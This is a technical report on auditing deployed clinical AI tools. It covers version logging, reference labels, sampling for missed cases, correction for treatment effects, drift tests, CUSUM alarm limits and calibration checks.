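When a question has one correct answer and the seven answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Agreement in San Diego was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which staff usually document plainly, and 86.4% on identifying infections, which requires interpreting free text. A hospital could send cases with split answers to a human reviewer first, but it would also need to check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because those answers can also be wrong.

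### Keeping track of versions

A useful version record covers the model's settings and data connections as well as the model itself, with the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it. The same model can behave differently after a change to its prompt, alert threshold or data feed. When the Bern hospital changed its data management system in 2024, for example, it had to map the new data to BEACON's inputs again, and an error in that mapping could have altered the scores without any change to the model.

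On the PACS-AI platform described earlier, clinicians cannot see a model's output unless the model has a versioned label that lists its intended use, known failure modes and last revalidation date. These labels also need checking, because Kadoury and colleagues found one that listed the wrong type of imaging. When a clinician corrects an outline drawn by a model, the platform logs the correction and the model's version. Unlike a thumbs-down, the correction shows where the error was.

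Vendors sometimes withhold version information, and US hospitals are about to lose one way of getting it. Since January 2025, vendors of certified health-record software have had to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool. These include its release and revision dates, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a new federal rule ends this duty on 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Critics replied that its real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. Once the duty ends, these teams will have to secure the information by contract and ask for it again at each update. Hospitals would have needed a log even with the 31 facts, because the facts describe a product and not its individual predictions.

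A hospital can also record calls without the vendor's help by placing software between its systems and the model. This software captures the inputs, the outputs and the time, but not changes the vendor makes on its own servers. Rerunning stored test cases, the method suggested earlier for small hospitals, can reveal such changes. If a risk score differs from the previous result for the same case, something has changed. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital would need to run each test case several times and look for a shift in the pattern of answers. Until the vendor supplies a version number, the hospital should log the version as "unknown" and include the date.

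Vendors have a legitimate concern that someone with many logged inputs and outputs could build an imitation of the model or extract information about its training data. Noori and colleagues suggest technical safeguards and agreements that forbid reverse engineering.

### What to keep and for how long

The standards organisation ASTM says hospitals should keep audit data for as long as the medical record, and for at least ten years. It wrote this rule for logs of access to patient information, but the reasoning also applies to AI logs, since a patient may complain years after the event. Amroze and colleagues warn that some hospitals delete even their ordinary audit logs after a limited time.

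Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, depending mostly on what the hospital stores. Assuming 5 kilobytes per record, the full eight months of the New York pilot would fill about 15 gigabytes. Scans, genomic data and the intermediate steps of language models take far more space. A hospital can store pointers to large files instead of copies, as Bern did with its database entries, but a pointer is useless once someone deletes or overwrites the file.

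MedLog allows hospitals to keep full detail during pilots and after major updates, and to save it only for a sample of cases or for risky ones at other times. Saving only risky cases is cheap, but it leaves out the apparently routine ones, where a slow decline or growing automation bias might first appear. For the image reader, a sensible policy would be:

- Keep the header, version, score and pointer to the scan for every case, for as long as the patient's record.
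- Keep the internal artifacts for all scans during the three months after an update, and for a random 5% of scans at other times.
- Suspend deletion for any case under investigation.

The 5% and the three months are only examples. The sample has to be random, or the hospital cannot use it to estimate error rates for all scans.

### Patient privacy and staff surveillance

MedLog records can contain names, diagnoses and test results, so they need the same protection as the health record: encryption, role-based access, and a record of who has read them. PACS-AI passed a privacy assessment under Québec's health information law, which Kadoury and colleagues consider stricter than European or US rules. The platform keeps all data inside the hospital and lets each site set its own retention period, which helped it pass.

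Patients' own access to these records is less settled. Noori and colleagues suggest storing only pointers in MedLog, which would keep it outside the records that US patients have a legal right to see. They also propose letting patients download the AI records from their care. A hospital that stored only pointers would have to offer these downloads voluntarily.

The log also records what staff do, so it can show that a particular doctor received an alert at 14:05 and ignored it. ASTM describes access logs as "powerful support documents for disciplinary and legal actions". *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that in malpractice cases these logs can establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later.

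An ignored alert is weak evidence of negligence. In the Vietnamese pilot, clinicians ignored alerts more often for the patients with the most severe tetanus, perhaps because they already knew how ill those patients were. If staff expect the log to be used against them, they may acknowledge every alert without reading it or stop giving honest feedback, which would make the data less useful for judging the model. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong say in how the logs are governed. A hospital can decide in advance who may see staff names and for what purpose, and use anonymous data for routine monitoring, but it cannot promise that a court will never ask for the names.

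### What a log cannot show without outcomes

The department could use the image reader's log to calculate how many scans failed to process, whether the share of flagged scans had changed and how quickly radiologists opened them. It could not use the log to tell which flags were correct or which cases the tool had missed. If radiologists rejected half of the flags, the department would not know from the log whether they or the tool were right. The 0.01 scores in Bern looked alarming only because the researchers knew which patients had gone on to develop circulatory failure.

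MedLog has a field for outcomes, but the hospital has to find them and connect them to the right output. The connection is often uncertain. Doctors in Bern ordered more laboratory tests after alarms, for example, but the patient's deterioration may have prompted both the alarm and the test. Noori and colleagues therefore suggest recording how strong each link is. A doctor's statement that the alarm led to the test is better evidence than a test order placed 15 minutes after the alarm. Outcomes can also arrive long after the output or be stored in another organisation's system. If neither the tool nor the radiologist finds anything suspicious on a scan, and another hospital diagnoses the patient six months later, the first hospital's log will remain incomplete unless someone asks for that diagnosis.

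## Finding out whether the model was right

An audit compares a model's outputs with reference labels, so a wrong label can make a correct output look like an error or hide a real error. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to use pathology results or the patient's final outcome where they can, and otherwise the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Departments often have to use the report, because most patients with a clear scan never have a biopsy.

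### Where reference labels come from

Some labels are outcomes that staff already record, such as a death, a transfer to intensive care or a new diagnosis. Hospitals record deaths reliably, but nobody can score a prediction of 30-day survival until the 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well such a model predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. That check would not catch an error that affects only predictions of deaths in the fourth week.

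A recorded diagnosis may be available sooner, but the model may have influenced it. In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine a hypothetical model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Staff may be more likely to record nausea in patients the model rated as high-risk, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they are. Software that searches records for the outcome may also make more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others.

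Biopsies, repeat scans and blood cultures are more objective, but doctors order them only for some patients. If every flagged patient has a follow-up scan and few of the others do, the hospital will confirm the true alarms but find few of the cases the model missed, so it will overestimate the model's sensitivity.

Almost every scan has a specialist's report, so these reports are the easiest labels to obtain for a model that reads images. Their main weakness is that the radiologist may have seen the model's output before writing the report. If the radiologist overlooks bleeding because the model did not flag it, the report will agree with the model, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

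For conditions that no single test can settle, such as sepsis, a hospital can ask a panel of specialists to review each case. But specialists often disagree about sepsis. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave 94 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, the same five written cases, each covering the patient's whole hospital stay. One case was deliberately obvious, and 93 of the 94 called it severe sepsis or septic shock. On the other four, agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In two of those cases, 49% diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock.

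Physicians who were strongly confident about the definitions agreed with each other no more than the rest did. Nearly all seemed to know the definitions, but they differed over whether a patient had an infection, whether organs were failing badly enough, and whether the infection was the cause. Only about 17% of the physicians invited completed the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for all specialists.

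If half of all specialists would call a case sepsis, the majority of a three-person panel will call it sepsis half the time, and a second panel could easily reverse the label. Reviewers should therefore label cases independently. The audit report should state how often they disagreed and give the model's results with the disputed cases counted each way.

### Deciding which predictions count

Auditors of an early-warning model also need a time for each label, because a warning is of little use once doctors have begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the first Epic sepsis model in three ways on the same 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

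| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria, so the model could again score well by detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, which may explain part of the drop. The last row is still the fairest test of a tool that is supposed to warn doctors.

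The official time of onset can be misleading too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the patient met the definition would count as early, but it would come four hours after their average starting time.

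Definitions of disease also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how international guidelines in 2016 replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on signs of inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction. A hospital that switches definitions may see its results change suddenly even though the model and the patients are the same. It can avoid this by relabelling a year of old cases under the new definition before comparing them with new ones.

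### Why a random sample finds so few misses

A department that reviews only flagged scans can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. In the worked example, the positive predictive value would be 27% whether the tool had missed 20 cases or 200. To find missed cases, the department also has to review unflagged scans.

The 9,330 unflagged scans contain only 20 misses, so a random review of 300 would find 0.6 on average, and more than half of such reviews would find none. Finding none proves little, because the upper 95% limit on the miss rate would still be about 1% (by a standard approximation, 3 divided by the number of scans reviewed). At that rate, the tool would have missed 93 cases, and its sensitivity would be 66% instead of 90%.

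The department can do better by dividing the scans into groups and reviewing a larger share where misses are likely. Suppose 100 unflagged scans are high-risk, because the radiologist's report mentions the condition or the patient came back within a month, and 18 of the 20 misses are among them. A typical result would be:

| Group | Scans | Reviewed | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
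| Flagged | 670 | 134 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Unflagged, high-risk | 100 | 100 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Other unflagged | 9,230 | 300 | 0 | 30.8 | 0 |

Each scan's weight is the number of scans in its group divided by the number reviewed, so each reviewed flagged scan stands for five. The estimated sensitivity is 180 ÷ (180 + 18 + 0), or 91%, close to the true 90%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 36 ÷ 54, or 67%, because the reviewers looked at every high-risk scan but only a fifth of the flagged ones.

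The large third group still makes the sensitivity estimate unstable. A single miss among the 300 scans would add 31 estimated cases and lower the sensitivity estimate to 79%. Pooling several months makes the result steadier. If the department reviewed 300 of these scans every month for a year and found no misses, the upper limit would fall to about 8 missed cases a month, and the sensitivity would be at least 87%, ignoring sampling error among the flagged scans. At ten minutes a scan, this would take 50 hours a month, so a department might reserve it for its riskiest tools.

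Reviewers should receive scans from all three groups in mixed order, without the tool's output. Otherwise they may look harder at the scans where they expect a miss.

### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists has published an example protocol for auditing a tool that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. The protocol is a design for departments to copy and contains no results.

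In the simple version, a reviewer checks the image and report for every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period. This gives the positive predictive value. The reviewer also looks up whether emergency doctors had noticed the pneumothorax before the report arrived, since the tool adds less if they usually had.

The in-depth version also covers X-rays that the tool did not flag. Software searches the reports for pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches each report to the tool's output. An expert radiologist then settles the disagreements, and the department calculates sensitivity and specificity. But if the tool and the report both miss a pneumothorax, the protocol counts the case as a true negative, which makes the sensitivity look too high. Reviewing a random sample of the X-rays on which both were negative would show how large this error is.

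The department runs the audit first in silent mode and again after launch. In the silent phase, it calculates what the college calls the enhanced detection rate, the share of all confirmed cases that the tool found but the original report did not mention. If the audit confirmed 100 cases and the tool had found 4 that the reports did not mention, the rate would be 4%. After launch, the department checks whether radiologists and emergency doctors recognise more cases than before.

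The college also gives an example of what should trigger a review. If disagreement between the tool and radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department would review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understood the cause. The college says that full expert review may be unnecessary when a department only wants to detect a change, provided it uses the same method each time. Skipping expert review saves a lot of work, but a change in how radiologists word their reports could then be mistaken for a change in the tool.

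### Having language models read the reports

Keyword searches work poorly when wording varies, and language models may do better. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to check a commercial triage tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull. The tool had processed 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025 and flagged 1,469 of them (4.9%).

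The researchers used nine language models to determine whether the summary at the end of each radiologist's report described acute bleeding and, if so, what type. Eight were open models run on the researchers' own computers, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers combined the answers by vote, for example counting a scan as positive if at least four of the eight open models labeled its report positive.

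Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the report summaries, covering every case in which the vote disagreed with the triage tool and a small sample of the others. They could not classify 236 (14%), which used ambiguous wording or phrases such as "no change". On the remaining 1,490, the best open model, Llama 3.3, found 85% of the reports that described bleeding and had a specificity of 72%. These were mostly difficult cases, so the models would probably do better on ordinary reports. Some errors occurred because the instructions did not define "intracranial" clearly enough, and models often counted scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull.

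The choice of language models also changed the apparent performance of the triage tool. Flanders and colleagues measured the tool's agreement with each set of labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scans, agreement was 0.57 with labels from the vote of all nine models and 0.52 with labels from GPT-4o alone. They conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one. The higher agreement is weak evidence for this, because it does not show which labels were correct.

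The radiologists who wrote the original reports had seen the triage tool's results, so they may have repeated some of its errors. The two reviewers checked report summaries, so the study is much better evidence of how well language models read reports than of how often the tool was right. In their study of false alarms, discussed earlier, Rohren and colleagues used GPT-4o on reports from 332,809 head scans and then reviewed the images as well as the reports for 200 scans. The tool had flagged all 200, so this manual review could not reveal what the tool had missed.

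Even a low rate of labelling errors matters when a condition is rare. Suppose a language model recognised every real case in the 10,000-scan example but wrongly found the condition in 1% of the other reports. This would add 93 false "misses" to the 20 real ones, and the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 62% instead of 90%. A department can use language models to sort reports, but radiologists need to check the cases where the language model and the tool disagree before anyone calculates a sensitivity. Using a language model to grade free text, such as a clinical note, raises further problems.

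### When a correct warning prevents the event

Flagging a head scan doesn't change whether it shows bleeding, but a risk score predicts an event that staff may still prevent. Although the earlier example of this problem, confounding by treatment, covered only flagged patients, the problem also lowers a score's measured sensitivity.

Suppose a score assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

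| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 120 | 180 |
| Unflagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged and did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |

A hospital that trusted its records might switch off a score that had helped 60 patients. Ansari and colleagues simulated the effect with a published model that predicts deterioration. They assumed that staff treated a growing share of the flagged patients, with increasingly good results. The model's AUROC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because the patients with the highest scores had become the least likely to deteriorate.

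Feng and colleagues prefer the name "interfering medical interventions" because a confounder, strictly defined, influences both treatment and outcome, while a prediction affects the outcome only through the treatment.

A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner, as the model predicted. This harm raises the model's AUROC. A hospital therefore can't easily interpret a rise or fall in measured accuracy after launch unless it knows how staff changed their treatment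 decisions.

### Did the Bern alarms lead to more tests?

To find out whether doctors responded to the BEACON alarms in intensive care, Noori and colleagues looked at orders for lactate tests. The frequency of testing was 74% in the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% at times without an alarm. They used only alarms that followed at least eight quiet hours, and took the comparison times from the same patients, within 72-hour windows around the alarms. After they adjusted for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm as at the comparison times (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

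The alarms may not have caused the extra tests, because doctors may have ordered them when the same patients were sicker, which could also be when the alarm sounded. A better comparison would use alarms that the system calculated but did not show. If testing rose just as much after hidden alarms, seeing the alarm would not explain the increase. The Bern records come from the intervention arm of a randomised trial that compares periods with and without alerts in two parts of the unit, so the hospital may be able to make this comparison.

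BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a lactate result above 2 mmol/L, together with low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. If the alarms do cause more testing, they can therefore make the model look more accurate than it is, as sepsis alerts can. Successful treatment makes the model look less accurate than it is, and a hospital cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

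### Ways to recover the true accuracy

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of flagged patients and see what happens to them. Once staff rely on the alerts, this raises an obvious ethical objection. In the 1,000-patient example, if 10 of the 200 alerts were withheld, about three patients would deteriorate when staff could have prevented it. The estimate would also be very imprecise, because with 10 patients a positive predictive value of 40% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Withholding 100 alerts would reduce the margin to about 10 points, but would lead to about 30 preventable deteriorations.

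Small effects require far more patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive the minimum number needed to detect that predictions change outcomes when researchers assign the predictions at random. The same arithmetic applies to shown and withheld alerts:

patients per group = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the shares of patients who deteriorate in the two groups, and 3.84 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. If alerts cut deterioration from 40% to 10%, 16 patients per group would be enough. If they cut it from 10% to 9%, each group would need about 6,600 patients, or roughly twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

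Withholding alerts is easier to defend when the outcome is not life-threatening. Feng and colleagues think hospitals might accept randomising alerts for nausea after surgery. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that groups of patients whose alerts are withheld are difficult to set up for models that predict death or readmission. Withholding a sepsis alert already in routine use seems too risky for patients.

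A hospital can instead compare periods with and without the model. If 10% of patients deteriorated before launch and 4% do now, it might conclude that the alerts prevent 60 cases per 1,000 patients. Adding these back to the flagged group would give the true figures in the table. However, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that before-and-after studies cannot separate a model's effect from underlying trends. If patients have become healthier and only 80 per 1,000 would now deteriorate without the alerts, the same hospital records would mean that staff had prevented 40 cases, and that the score's true sensitivity was 75% and its positive predictive value 30%.

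Alternating periods at random between wards, as in the Bern trial, accounts for most seasonal changes and trends. Some patients still go without alerts, which is easiest to justify at launch, before anyone knows whether the alerts help.

Causal adjustment leaves the alerts on for everyone and estimates how many events the extra treatment prevented. In the simplest version of the method that Ansari and colleagues propose, the hospital multiplies the effect of the treatment by the number of additional patients who received it. If treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points on average and 200 more patients receive it, it prevents 60 events. The corrected positive predictive value is then:

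recorded value + events prevented ÷ alerts = 10% + 60 ÷ 200 = 40%

The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker, often for reasons that are never recorded, and this can make a treatment seem less effective than it is. If the hospital estimated an effect of 20 points instead of 30, the corrected value would be 30%, and no test on the same data could reveal the error. Ansari and colleagues show that the error shrinks when alerts hardly change the number of patients treated, for example because intensive care beds are always full. Their method also assumes a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit BEACON's repeated scores.

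For a high-risk score, a hospital could measure accuracy in silent mode before launch and after each major update. Between those measurements, it could use causal adjustment with a range of plausible treatment effects. It can also track how many unflagged patients deteriorate. In the example, 20 out of 800 deteriorate with or without the extra treatment, so the figure needs no correction unless staff have started to watch unflagged patients less closely because there was no alert.

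## Detecting that performance has changed

A tool's measured sensitivity varies from month to month even if its true performance stays the same, so a department with reference labels has to decide which dips to take seriously. The department may also notice that its patients or scanners have changed, but that alone does not mean the tool has become worse.

### Two questions and two tests

Dolin and colleagues turn these into separate hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which says that nothing important has happened, and rejects it only if the results would otherwise be very unlikely. The first test asks whether the data have changed:

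- null hypothesis: p₀ = p₁
- alternative: p₀ ≠ p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after launch. The second test asks whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed margin:

- null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
- alternative: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the values of a measure such as sensitivity before and after launch, and τ is the largest drop clinicians would accept. The data a hospital needs depend on what it wants to detect.

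| Possible change | What the hospital compares | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | Inputs then and now | None |
| Frequency of the condition (label shift) | Share of cases with the condition | Enough to estimate one percentage |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes (concept drift) | Inputs and labels together | Many |
| Performance | The model's outputs and the labels | Enough for the chosen margin |

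Dolin and colleagues suggest testing performance after a data test finds a change. Because input tests miss pure concept drift, a hospital should also test performance on a fixed schedule.

Suppose the image reader's sensitivity was 90% on 600 cases in silent mode, the margin is 5 percentage points, and sensitivity on the latest 600 cases is 83%. The 7-point drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the true drop could still be 5 points or less (p = 0.15), so the test raises no alarm. For an alarm at the usual 5% significance level, the observed sensitivity would have to be below about 82%.

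The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for demonstrating it. With only 50 new cases, measured sensitivity could fall to 76% without an alarm. To show that performance has held, a hospital has to swap the hypotheses and assume that the drop exceeds the margin until the data show otherwise. With 600 new cases, the tool would then need a measured sensitivity of about 88% to pass.

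### Why changed data may not mean worse performance

Tests on inputs need no labels and can run the same day. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will be admitted to hospital within a year. Nurses use the predictions to decide whom to contact first. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, the blood level of an enzyme called lactate dehydrogenase. Staff traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March.

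Noori and colleagues report that Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. Eighteen months after the switch, the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Few nurses would treat a patient differently if the predicted risk changed from 12% to 12.1%. The alarm was still useful, because the same shift in an input with more influence on the prediction could have caused real harm.

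Healthcare in Europe's *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals* describes a York University study of seven hospitals in the Toronto area. The researchers built a model to predict deaths in hospital and simulated its deployment. According to *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI*, a fall in the use of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, measurably reduced the model's accuracy for groups such as patients with respiratory disorders.

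The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient populations of many deployed models at once. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed. That AUROC was an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19, so it did not measure the model's performance on the new disease.

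*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a tool that guides the use of blood cultures from October 2021 to September 2022. Control charts showed no violations in AUROC or calibration, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the training data included no such patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration got worse between 2016 and 2021, especially during the pandemic. Deaths and hospital admissions became less common among the patients scored, and the score's positive predictive value fell. Its sensitivity and false positive rate also worsened. A change only in how common the outcomes were (label shift) would have left both unchanged, so the mix of patients or the meaning of the inputs must also have changed.

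Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show that an input alarm can be correct and still irrelevant to performance. An image classifier converts each X-ray into a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score for each disease. The researchers altered these lists only in ways that have no effect in the last layer, so every disease score stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor that tracked the lists still raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the scores raised none.

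Performance also worsened without being detected. In a further experiment with two other networks, the researchers shifted the disease scores directly. The monitor that watched the lists missed all six shifts, including four that worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The image changes in these experiments were artificial, and the two main models performed below the researchers' own quality threshold. Still, one counterexample among the six tests was enough to refute the idea that detectable drift implies harm.

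Newer methods try to estimate performance without labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that limits the risk of false alarms even when the hospital checks it repeatedly. Any such alarm needs a substitute for the missing labels, and a good one may be hard to find. When Badea and colleagues trained a model to predict the classifiers' errors, the model explained less than 10% of the variation in error between images. In their main experiment, the average predicted probability was the best indicator that the Brier score had worsened, but a poor indicator that AUROC had fallen.

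Input tests can also show when the audit sample has gone out of date. In an example from Kore and colleagues, a tool is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks 90 men and 10 women a month, and measures an accuracy of 89%. If its patients become 90% women and it keeps the old sample, it will still measure 89%, though the true figure has fallen to 81%.

### A CUSUM chart for missed cases

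The performance test compares two blocks of cases, so a department that runs it quarterly may not learn of a sudden failure for three months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every labelled case. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* notes that hospitals often use such charts to monitor surgeons, and the same formula works for a model.

Suppose the image reader normally misses 10% of scans with the condition, and the department wants to know quickly if this rises to 20%. The chart scores each confirmed positive case by how much more likely the result would be at 20% than at 10%:

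- A miss adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.69.
- A hit adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.12.

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

Using logarithms lets the department add up evidence it would otherwise have to multiply. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen limit, here 3.5. If the sum starts at zero, eight misses among 24 consecutive positive cases would be enough to set off the alarm.

At a miss rate of 10%, the scores average −0.037 per case and the sum stays near zero most of the time. At 20% they average +0.044, so the sum needs roughly 80 confirmed positive cases to reach 3.5. A department that checks all 200 positive cases a month would have them in under two weeks. One that checks ten a month would need about eight months. (The true average delay is somewhat shorter, about 63 cases, because the sum cannot fall below zero.)

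*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor at zero prevents past success from hiding a new problem. Without the floor, a year of normal performance on 2,400 positive cases would take the sum to about −88. The tool could then miss 20% of cases for almost ten months before the sum even returned to zero.

The chart's reliability depends on the labels and on how the department selects cases. If the department finds misses mainly through complaints and returning patients but checks only a few of the hits, a tool that works normally will set off the alarm.

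Some cases are also harder than others. Risk-adjusted charts allow for this by giving each case its own expected risk of a bad outcome, p. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a bad outcome, each bad outcome adds ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)] to the running total and each good one adds ln[1 ÷ (1 + p)]. In the heart surgery data that *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* uses, a patient with the lowest risk score had about a 2.5% chance of dying, and one with a score of 30 had about a 20% chance. The first patient's death would add 0.67 and the second's would add 0.51. An image reader's chart could similarly give less weight to a missed bleed that most radiologists would find difficult to see.

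An alarm does not identify the cause of a change in performance, which may lie outside the model being monitored. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a 2023 simulation in which a model predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a different model, for kidney injury, came into use.

### Choosing the limit

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but delays real ones. The figures below are approximate averages for the image reader. Each time cell gives the delay in detecting a 20% miss rate, followed by the time between false alarms while the miss rate is still 10%.

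| Limit | Positive cases to detection | Positive cases between false alarms | 200 checked a month | 10 checked a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 41 | 330 | 6 days; 7 weeks | 4 months; 3 years |
| 3.5 | 63 | 1,040 | 9 days; 5 months | 6 months; 9 years |
| 4.5 | 85 | 3,000 | 13 days; 15 months | 9 months; 25 years |
| 5.5 | 107 | 8,500 | 16 days; 3.5 years | 11 months; 70 years |

A department that checks every positive case should probably choose 5.5, because it would learn of a change one week later but avoid a false alarm every five months. A department that checks ten a month would do better with 2.5, because it can tolerate a false alarm every three years, and with 5.5 it would wait even longer to learn that misses had doubled.

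*Severe head injury in children*, a study of deaths in intensive care, equates chart limits of 2.9 and 4.6 with error rates of 5% and 1%. These rates come from a test that stops once it reaches a decision. A chart that returns to zero and keeps running will eventually raise a false alarm, whatever its limit, so the number of cases between false alarms is a better guide than an error rate.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off for charts that track differences in accuracy between patient groups. Doubling the limit cut false alarms by more than 80%, but detections over 48 test runs fell from 41 to 38, and the average delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. In one group of patients, the highest limit eliminated false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns against choosing it for that reason alone. The right limit depends on how much harm a model that has gotten worse can do during the delay and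 how much work a false alarm causes.

### Calibration

For a model that gives probabilities, the simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the model predicts 120 readmissions in a month and 90 occur, the ratio is 0.75, which means the model overestimates risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center calculated this ratio each month for a readmission model in live use. The hospital could not count patients who were readmitted elsewhere, and such gaps make a model seem to overestimate risk more than it does.

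An overall ratio near 1 can also hide errors in opposite directions. The missed-appointment model in New York underestimated absences in the evening and overestimated them at other times. Its predictions also depended too heavily on whether staff had changed an appointment after booking. The predicted risk was 10.2 percentage points higher for changed appointments than for unchanged ones, but the actual absence rate was only 3.8 points higher. A hospital should therefore calculate the ratio separately for bands of predicted risk and for the main types of case.

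### Subgroups and small numbers

Drift may affect only certain subgroups, as *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) points out, but results for small groups vary more by chance. This variation can easily cause an alarm, as a pilot in Bern's intensive care unit shows. Over the whole pilot, BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. Noori and colleagues also calculated the gap between women and men for successive 18-day periods and entered it in a CUSUM chart. In early February 2026 the gap reached 0.311, and the chart's cumulative sum rose to 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, before falling again.

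The researchers think the alarm was probably due to small numbers, and the chart's design supports this explanation. The pilot included only 64 women, about ten per period. The researchers estimated the normal variation in the gap from just two periods, then set the limit at four times that estimate. An estimate from two values can easily be several times too small, which would make the limit far too low.

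The brief alarm is weak evidence about the overall gap between 0.81 and 0.87, because the chart measured change from the first two periods. A model that had always performed worse for women could have produced a flat line. To judge a constant gap, a hospital has to compare the groups directly over a longer period and calculate a margin of error for the difference.

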